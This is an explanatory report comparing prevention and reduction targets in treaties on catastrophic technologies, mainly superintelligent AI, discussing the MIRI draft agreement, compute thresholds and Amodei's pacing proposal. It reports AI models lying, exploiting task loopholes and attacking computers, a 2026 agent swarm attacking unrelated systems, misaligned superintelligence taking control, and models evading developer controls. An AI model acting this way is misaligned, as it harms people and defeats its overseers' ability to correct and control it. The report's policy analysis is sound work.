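# Whether treaties on catastrophic technology risks should aim at prevention or at reduction

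## What prevention and reduction targets are

States make treaties on dangerous technologies to restrict something that could kill people or do other damage on a very large scale, such as a weapon, a chemical or a type of AI system. Early in the work the drafters have to decide whether they want the dangerous thing gone or want less of it. Take an imaginary industrial chemical, Q, which manufacturers find useful and which could kill hundreds of thousands of people if a large store of it leaked. Two teams of drafters might write:

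> Draft A. No Party shall make, hold or use Q. Each Party shall destroy any Q it holds within five years.

> Draft B. No Party shall hold more than ten tonnes of Q. Each Party shall reduce its holdings below that amount as far as practicable.

Under Draft A, a state has no Q and no lawful factory for it, though it keeps the chemists, the know-how and probably some of the equipment. Under Draft B, it keeps ten tonnes of Q, the factory, the customers and considerable influence over what "practicable" means. If sixty states join under Draft B, they may lawfully hold 600 tonnes between them. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, sent governments a similar pair of drafts on statelessness in the 1950s, one to eliminate it and one to reduce it.

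### The terms

A hazard is the thing or activity that can cause the harm, here Q. Risk covers both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The International Law Commission (2001), in its articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities, defined risk as the combined effect of the two, and deliberately included both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. It called activities of the second kind ultra-hazardous. Treaties on catastrophic technologies deal mostly with these activities, for which a clean safety record is weak evidence of safety. A plant with a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year will very probably run for decades without one.

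Under a prevention target, states aim to keep a hazard from ever existing or to eliminate it. Under a reduction target, they aim to cut, cap or manage the hazard or its risk, and some of it remains. A phase-out is a timetable that ends at zero, and a phase-down is one that ends above zero. The two can look identical for the first few years. For example, states might agree to cut a hazardous substance from ten tonnes to six and then to three. The target is reduction if the timetable ends at three tonnes and prevention if it continues to zero.

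Drafters can also combine the aims. A staged target changes from one aim to the other on a set date or when a stated condition is met. For example, a cap could become a ban once a cheap substitute for Q exists. Under a mixed target, the treaty bans a defined core of the hazard, such as the most volatile form of Q, and limits the rest.

Lawyers usually speak of preventing harm rather than preventing the hazard that could cause it. The International Law Commission uses "prevention" for whatever states do before the damage, as opposed to repairing it or paying for it afterwards. Its 2001 articles on prevention apply only to activities that international law does not prohibit. Under them, a hazardous factory can keep running with a government permit, and a neighbouring state has a right to be consulted but no veto. In this report's terms, that is mostly reduction, so a treaty with "prevention"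 in its title may contain no prevention target.

### Where the target sits

A target can appear in a treaty's title and preamble, in its operative articles, or in its annexes and exemptions. The articles and annexes determine the operative obligation, or what a party must do, which can be much weaker than the aim stated in the title and preamble. For example, an annex to Draft A that let each party keep one tonne of Q for medical research would change the treaty's target from zero to a reduction, even if the title stayed the same.

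The climate treaties show these layers, with prevention in the objective, limitation in an article on duties and percentages in an annex. The International Court of Justice went through them in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' duties on climate change. The objective of the 1992 Framework Convention is to hold greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Two articles later, developed countries take on a duty to adopt policies that limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels. The Court noted that the overall objective came with no specific, legally binding figure. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added figures in its Annex B, which lists targets for 37 states and the European Union. Those that were parties had to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. The objective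 and the duty are consistent as long as some level of emissions is safe, but a duty to limit cannot achieve prevention where no safe level exists.

Some treaty titles do not show whether the aim is prevention or reduction. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons has "Prohibitions or Restrictions" in its title, and its rules are in separate protocols. A state that joins must accept at least two of these protocols, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, so two members may have different duties.

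The stated aim still has legal weight, because courts interpret a treaty's articles in light of its object and purpose. In 2025, the International Court of Justice read the duty to prepare a national climate plan under the 2015 Paris Agreement together with the agreement's temperature goal. It concluded that the plans, taken together, must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and rejected several governments' argument that each state could put whatever it liked into its plan. Negotiators who accept an ambitious aim because the treaty's articles look undemanding may later find that judges interpret those articles more strictly because of it.

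### Conduct and result

Lawyers also sort duties by what counts as a breach. Under an obligation of result, a state breaks the law if the required result does not come about. Under an obligation of conduct it breaks the law only if it fails to use the means at its disposal; if it does everything it can and still falls short, it has complied. This distinction cuts across the one between zero and less, so a drafter has four kinds of clause to choose from:

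| | Obligation of result | Obligation of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim of zero** | No Party shall hold Q. | Each Party shall use all means available to it to stop anyone on its territory from making Q. |
| **Aim of less** | No Party shall hold more than ten tonnes of Q. | Each Party shall make its best efforts to reduce its holdings of Q. |

A state with eleven tonnes is in breach of the cap at the bottom left. A state where a criminal gang makes Q in a warehouse may fully comply with the clause at the top right, provided its police did what they reasonably could. A firm cap can therefore constrain a state more than a soft ban, and anyone comparing the record of prevention and reduction treaties has to check that the difference in results does not come from the firmness of the obligations, shown in the columns.

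The Court found both kinds of duty in the Paris Agreement. Preparing and communicating a climate plan is an obligation of result. Pursuing domestic measures to achieve the plan is an obligation of conduct, so a state does not guarantee that it will meet the figures in its plan. The Court added that neither kind of obligation is inherently more onerous, and that some obligations have features of both. It also said that a state with a duty to adopt policies must adopt ones capable of achieving the goal, not just any policy as a formality.

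### The duty to prevent where no treaty sets a target

States have some duty of prevention even without a treaty. Article 3 of the Commission's 2001 articles states this duty most concisely and includes both aims. The state where a hazardous activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states, "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof". The Commission explained in its commentary that the phrase "at any event" puts prevention first. Only where full prevention is not possible may the state instead reduce the possibility of harm to its lowest point.

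This is an obligation of conduct. The standard is due diligence, roughly the care expected of a good government, and the Commission said expressly that it does not guarantee the total elimination of risk. More dangerous activities require more care, so ultra-hazardous ones call for much stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement. What a state must do therefore depends heavily on who decides that full prevention was not possible. The Commission partly addressed this by placing the heavier burden of proof on the state that hosts the activity.

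The articles offer limited guidance on weapons and other technologies that people may misuse deliberately, because they cover only harm that follows physically from an activity. In the Commission's example of stockpiled weapons, the articles cover an explosion in the depot but not a later decision to fire the weapons. The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), their special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only "took note" of them.

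The 2025 climate opinion carries more authority, although an advisory opinion does not decide a case between states. The Court held that customary international law, the body of rules that arises from what states generally do and accept as law, includes a duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and that this duty applies to the climate. UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary from the UN's regional information centre, points out that states outside the main climate agreements therefore have the duty too. The duty is again one of conduct, so each state must use all the means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed whatever the circumstances. States must do more when the harm is more probable and serious, and the Court called the standard for climate change "stringent".

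In describing what states must do to prevent this harm, the Court referred to deep, rapid and sustained reductions in emissions. The law therefore aims to prevent the harm by reducing the hazard. States write treaties to set the size of the reductions, the deadline and the inspections, which customary law does not specify. How far this law applies beyond the environment is also unsettled. The Court confined itself to existing law and declined to anticipate future rules, so anyone who applies the opinion to AI is arguing by analogy.

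### How a treaty comes to bind a state, and how it stops

Negotiators adopt a treaty's text, which then opens for signature. For most multilateral treaties, signing does not yet commit a state to any positive duties, though the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory consents to the treaty's obligations later by ratifying, which usually follows approval at home and means depositing a formal document with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can often accede instead, which has the same effect in one step. The treaty binds these states only once it enters into force, which commonly requires a minimum number of ratifications or ratification by particular states. This can take years, as it did for the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies most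 of these rules and did not enter into force until January 1980.

A reservation is a unilateral statement by which a state joining a treaty seeks to exclude or modify some of its provisions as they apply to itself. It must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and drafters may bar reservations altogether or allow only certain ones, according to the UN glossary reproduced in WUNRN's *Terms for UN Member State Treaty Actions, as RESERVATIONS* (2013). Reserving the right to keep two tonnes of Q would contradict the purpose of Draft A, but a request for twelve tonnes instead of ten under Draft B would be much harder to reject on that ground. Many arms-control treaties also let a party withdraw after a fixed period of notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the period is three months. Such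 a clause makes states less afraid to join, but it also gives a lawful first step to a state planning a breakout, which is a rapid move from compliance to possession of what the treaty bans or limits.

### Frontier AI, superintelligence and compute thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as developers build stronger ones. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist, so a prevention target for ASI would be a promise never to build it, and draft treaties containing such a promise define ASI differently. A compute threshold is a limit on the total number of calculations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a system. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk once its training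 has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless its developer shows otherwise. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying six by the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and by the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments comes to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

States could use such a threshold for prevention, by forbidding all training above it, or for reduction, by allowing that training under licence and inspection. In both cases the threshold measures the computation used to train a system, which is only a rough guide to what the system can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. The Commission faced a similar difficulty in 2001, when it considered annexing a list of hazardous activities to its articles. It decided against a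 list, partly because new technology would soon make any list outdated and partly because the risk depends mostly on how, where and for what purpose people carry out the activity.

### What the choice turns on

Some of the disagreement between supporters of the two aims is about values, such as how much benefit people should give up for safety. But much of it is about facts, including who would join each treaty and whether its limits would tighten over time. Draft A would remove a twentieth of the world's Q if it attracted fifty states that together owned that much, while Draft B would remove half if every owner joined and halved its stock. This comparison assumes that the remaining owners would refuse Draft A and that a ban has no effect on states outside it. A limit of ten tonnes may be the first step towards five and then none, or governments and manufacturers may settle for ten.

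The drafts also differ in what inspectors can check. Under Draft A, any Q they find is evidence of a breach, while under Draft B they have to establish a total, and lawful stocks may hide unlawful ones. But a ban is only as clear as its definition of what is banned, and for a type of AI system that definition may be the hardest part. Finally, the drafts differ in residual risk, the chance of catastrophe that remains when every party complies. If a single tonne of Q is enough to poison a city, a cap of ten tonnes makes the disaster less likely but barely changes the worst case. Draft A leaves less residual risk for as long as it holds, and how long it holds depends partly on how quickly a state that leaves could start making Q again.

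## The case for a prevention target

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft treaty against artificial superintelligence (ASI), begins by conceding that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues make an exception for ASI because they think it could plausibly cause human extinction and because nobody yet knows how to build it safely. They work in the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and published the draft in November 2025.

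Their worry comes from how developers make AI systems. A training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the system performs well, and engineers cannot reliably tell from those numbers why it makes a particular choice. Scher and colleagues expect companies to build ASI before they solve "alignment", the problem of making a system pursue the aims people intended. They point out that current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

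Their argument does not require certainty about this. Many experts, they write, put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, which they consider enough to justify a halt. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800 million lives, before counting anyone not yet born. The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but most gave less. These estimates are opinions, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against.

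Each of the arguments below for a target of zero assumes that ASI could do unlimited harm. Some critics reject this premise. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 essay in Persuasion, dismisses the takeover scenario as a science-fiction trope and recommends ordinary standards and testing for the more powerful systems. If that is right, the case for zero loses most of its force.

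### Why supporters want zero

States and companies have usually learned to manage dangerous technologies by studying their failures, such as aircraft crashes. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most AI disasters, including large cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and so could learn from them. But if a misaligned ASI took control, nobody could apply the lesson. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake, so a good record with weaker systems would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe. A reduction target would leave some chance of such a takeover each year, and that chance would accumulate.

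Delay could have irreversible costs too. The Persuasion essay lists pandemics, asteroid strikes and runaway climate change as threats that advanced AI might help people survive. Scher and colleagues partly address this by proposing to keep existing AI systems in use and encourage specialised ones, for example in medicine, but they accept that a halt gives up some benefits. The argument from irreversibility therefore favours a ban only if building ASI soon would add more danger than it removed.

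Reduction treaties often leave a hazard with owners whom other states trust to be careful. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that superintelligence has no such owners. Nuclear weapons are tools that people decide to use, he says, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and endanger the state that built it as much as its rivals. On this view, no quota would be safe. The argument depends on alignment remaining unsolved, since a state that could control a superintelligence would gain a great deal from owning the only one.

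A single breach might also be enough to cause a catastrophe. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the weapons without joining and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues would count a similar record on ASI as a failure, because a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". This strengthens the case for a target of zero breaches but also makes the target much harder to meet. A ban would fail if even one country built ASI, so its supporters need a way to stop states that never signed it.

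Supporters also expect a ban to create a clearer norm. Scher and colleagues argue that most AI researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so making work on ASI socially unacceptable would stop much of it without any inspection. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines on recombinant DNA. The precedent is only partial, because the biologists ruled out a few especially dangerous experiments and carried on with the rest. Scher and colleagues also cite the protocol against blinding laser weapons, which bans using and transferring the weapons but, as they note, not making or testing them.

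Finally, a limit can legitimise whatever it permits. A company that holds nine tonnes of Q under a ten-tonne cap can truthfully tell its neighbours that it complies with international law. Miotti made a related objection in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for "pacing" AI development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argued that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat at the end of it. That claim is too strong, since a slowdown could also give researchers time. Scher and colleagues, who also want a ban, think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially for this reason, though they doubt it would be long enough. Miotti's objection is stronger if the slower pace has no stopping point, because developers would then reach the same hazard later.

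### How a ban on superintelligence becomes a limit on training

Under Article I of the MIRI agreement, each party must not develop or deploy ASI, or seek to, and must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. It must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development in states outside the agreement. This appears to be an obligation of result, so a government would be in breach if a secret laboratory on its territory built an ASI, even if its police had searched thoroughly.

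The drafters define ASI as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not use this definition, because the only conclusive test would be the catastrophe. Nobody knows how far present systems are from ASI either, so Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", which later articles specify. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but no one can confidently predict that before training, so they chose to limit the total computation used in training, which people can measure.

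The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the case for a halt to a general audience. Its online companion, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has almost the same Article I and the same definition of ASI. The numbers in *Article IV* of that draft also match those of the MIRI agreement, but the two texts differ on who can approve what:

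| Computation used in training | The book's draft treaty | The MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run in advance and gives a new international agency its code and access to its data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The agency can monitor or pause it. | The state makes a similar report, but an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing, on site. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list. |
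| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless two-thirds of a 15-member council allow an exception | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body allows an exception and neither the United States nor China vetoes it |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The exceptions are for uses such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training deals with models that already exist. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, so governments cannot recall them, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

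Both drafts set the ban well below the level at which anyone has seen catastrophic danger. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted computation. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The EU threshold is ten times higher, and a developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but may still train the model.

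Scher and colleagues give two reasons for such a large margin. First, people would lose some useful systems if the limit were too low, but they might lose everything if it were too high. Second, training methods were likely to improve before any agreement took effect, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would by then be more capable than one trained with the same computation in 2025. These reasons support having a margin but don't show that it should be threefold rather than thirtyfold. The book's numbers are best guesses, according to its annotations.

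One objection is that states cannot ban something they cannot define. The drafters reply that they do not have to locate the point at which ASI begins. They need only a measurable line safely short of it and a presumption that anyone who crosses the line without permission is trying to build ASI. They add that quantitative caps avoid disputes over vague words. This works reasonably well as law, because a court or an inspector could apply the 10²⁴ limit without a theory of intelligence. But the drafters still have to choose the number under uncertainty, and the ban now covers many systems that are probably harmless. Their precedents for numerical limits are mostly reduction treaties, such as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the 1974 cap on the size of underground nuclear tests. Their agreement aims to prevent ASI entirely, but its operative obligations leave most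 other AI legal within limits.

### Chips, research and inspectors

To enforce a limit on computation, inspectors have to know where the computers are. The MIRI agreement would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At an optimistic but realistic speed, these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a slightly smaller hidden cluster could therefore avoid the monitoring rules easily, but would need about two years to reach the banned range.

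At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun a sample of the work. They could also fit slow cables between the chips, which would obstruct training but still allow finished models to run, because training with the methods of 2025 requires the chips to exchange far more data. Scher and colleagues expect the largest data centres to be easy to find because of their size and electricity use. Small clusters are harder to find. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but the drafters' timetable, in an appendix, allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

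Governments would also restrict research. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, and if that continued, a limit on training would soon miss dangerous systems. Article VIII therefore covers better ways to train general-purpose systems, methods of training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The agreement's technical body would classify each activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under supervision. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. The book's draft is broader and restricts all research into forms of AI other than machine learning.

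Inspectors would check compliance with these rules by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative approach to AI and go undetected. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because an alternative that needed little computation would also avoid the limits on chips and training.

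### Who would run the ban

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier development takes place there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. Other states would have a practical reason to join, since only members could own large clusters of AI chips. Members could impose sanctions on a state that tried to build ASI and then, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, four times the period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters first.

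At the start, the two countries would be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. This protects the rules against pressure to weaken them, as the drafters intend, but it also makes them hard to tighten. The head of the technical body could lower a training limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep it. Surprise inspections also need consensus, so as the draft is worded, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services. The book's draft avoids this problem by having a council of 15 approve inspections by majority vote, but Washington and Beijing would have to accept being outvoted on a matter of national security.

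Supporters argue that military powers have a reason to accept a prevention target. Lord Hunt, a member of Britain's upper house, argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that countries racing for a military advantage could lose control of the armed forces into which they had built AI. This risk gives a government a reason to prefer that nobody builds ASI, but not to trust that its rival has stopped, which is why so much of the MIRI draft is about inspection.

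### When the ban would end

The MIRI agreement is meant to postpone ASI, possibly for decades, as the word "premature" in its title indicates. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years and a settled consensus that their methods work on ASI. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project would develop ASI. These conditions are in the drafters' explanation, not in the articles, which give the agreement unlimited duration.

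The best-known call for a ban also sets conditions for lifting it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports going ahead. The second condition, which has no counterpart on the MIRI list, means that even a safe ASI would stay banned if most people did not want it. This condition reflects the institute's complaint in its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that companies are pursuing the technology without the public's consent.

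More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The signatures show that the idea appeals well beyond one political camp. They are weaker evidence of what a treaty should contain, because people can endorse two conditions without agreeing on who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. Both proposals would end the ban when conditions are met, so they are staged targets in form, although the target for now is zero.

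### What supporters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, impose losses on industry and investors, and expose some secrets to foreign inspectors. They also acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers, but they think an unregulated race is more likely to end in tyranny, with a handful of people controlling the most powerful technology ever built. They chose to leave existing chips in use under supervision. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a breakout might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of the AI they already have.

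They believed in November 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it at once, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. Once a system could do serious harm just by running, or could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what every large model was doing, which is much harder than detecting a training run. Miotti adds that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Both points are reasons to act early, but they also mean that this kind of ban may become unworkable before governments are ready to adopt it.

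Political will is the largest gap, as the drafters say in their abstract. Support has grown somewhat since then. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the British parliament had asked the government to back MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government said a ban was not the right approach. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills with the same aim existed in Britain and the United States. Later that month, Miotti (2026) urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

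Miotti argues that nuclear diplomacy shows rivals can co-operate when they have to. People also doubted that non-proliferation was possible, he writes, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But that record shows restraint between states that kept their arsenals, which falls short of prevention. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement argues more modestly that many policies lack political support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly provides it. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect that support to come in time.

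Supporters disagree about what to do in the meantime. The book's annotations advise against smaller first steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route as one possibility, without recommending it. It starts with joint declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The ban comes only after the United States and China have tested ways to check on each other.

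## The case for a reduction target

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes that companies and governments slow the growth in AI systems' abilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He is asking for limits on his own business, but he also has a commercial interest in governments allowing it to continue.

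Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei. First, AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He fears this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Then, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

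Amodei thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models can now deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment. This is a good reason for delay, but it doesn't by itself favour a slowdown over a ban, because researchers could also study existing models under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

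### What Amodei asks of states

Amodei's plan has three steps, each involving governments. First, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic has committed to this, and he wants governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need a waiver from competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

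The third step has four levels, as the policy analyst Aditya Sinha explains in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express). The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and the highest is a full pause. At the third level, states would put a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's model for this is SALT, the arms talks that led the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their long-range missiles in the 1970s. The ban on bioweapons is a prevention target, and a full pause would be one for as long as it lasted. The speed limit is a reduction target, because developers would still build more capable systems, but later.

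In November, Amodei (2026) made the speed limit more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require developers to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. The required wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *AI*, a post in Parekh's (2026) technology newsletter. Anthropic adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

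The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off. On that assumption, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months in total, roughly the extra year that Amodei hopes for. The 14-day waits in Anthropic's own rule would add only 12 weeks. The real delay might be shorter in both cases, because developers could use the wait for work they had to do anyway. Häggström thinks the whole approach is wrong, and compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car.

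A reduction target also gives the owners of the hazard a continuing role in controlling it. Sinha points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas Amodei's evaluators would enter a company by invitation and under contract to it. He adds that if governments required certificates for models above a certain ability, the leading companies might keep their lead. But employees are asking for limits too, along with outsiders and chief executives. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international co-ordination, according to IFP, an American think tank.

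### Why slow down instead of stopping

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build powerful AI safely.

Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, so if he is right, a ban lasting decades could lead to a very large number of avoidable deaths. His forecast is optimistic, since drug trials take years however quickly a computer finds the drug. The number of avoidable deaths also depends on how many cures need more powerful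 general systems, since Scher and colleagues would still allow specialised medical AI. Amodei's slowdown would also delay cures, but to a lesser extent.

His belief that people can build AI safely matters more. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so its probability is not fixed. He says they can never reduce the risk to zero, but can make it very small with the right choices. If so, a reduction target is the right aim in itself, and a ban would give up large benefits to remove a small remaining danger.

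The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but questions whether the same methods will work on systems far more capable than people. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the research group AI Futures Project, agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that very small risk is a sensible goal, but thinks reaching it would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

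Amodei does not ask for a slowdown of many years because, he argues, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, a claim Bauschard (2026) examines in *The Race to What?*. If they slow by more, he expects Chinese developers to overtake them, take the same risks with alignment and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily. Lifland instead argues that if making AI safe takes longer than this short lead allows, governments need an international agreement. He would pause AI research now and try very hard to negotiate one.

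The lead may be less fragile than either of them suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind, but 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models and copy proven methods, which saves them the cost of finding those methods themselves. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, though by less. This helps the case for reduction, because a country could benefit somewhat from starting alone. It also weakens the case for a treaty, since the United States might manage a modest slowdown without one.

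It is also difficult to ask China to co-operate while trying to widen the lead over it, which Amodei wants to do with export controls on chips. Sinha describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. The model is simple, but the tension it illustrates is real, because governments that treat AI as a contest to win will find it harder to persuade a rival that they want everyone to be safer.

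### Adjusting the response as the risk changes

The Chinese researcher Liu Chong makes a case for reduction that depends less on who is ahead. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has links to China's Ministry of State Security. In September 2026, he argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous systems, according to 최's report for the South Korean news agency Newspim, *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. He therefore prefers a system in which governments raise or lower their response as the risk changes, rather than one that starts with negotiating abstract red lines.

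For this, the two countries would need a common vocabulary. They would have to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Liu says they would not have to share their models or adopt the same industrial policy. The arrangement should be modest enough to survive even if their competition worsened. Beijing seems to be thinking along similar lines. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (2026) that, according to Chinese state media, Beijing wanted the next US-China talks to discuss how to classify and grade AI risks.

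A treaty could set requirements in three grades. Under the lowest, a developer would tell both governments about a large training run. Once a model could break into well-defended computers, the middle grade would require outside experts to test it before further training. Once a model evaded its developer's controls, the highest grade would require training to stop. States could agree to the first grade now and revise the others as they learned more. A ban based on a fixed compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, would force them to choose the threshold when they know least.

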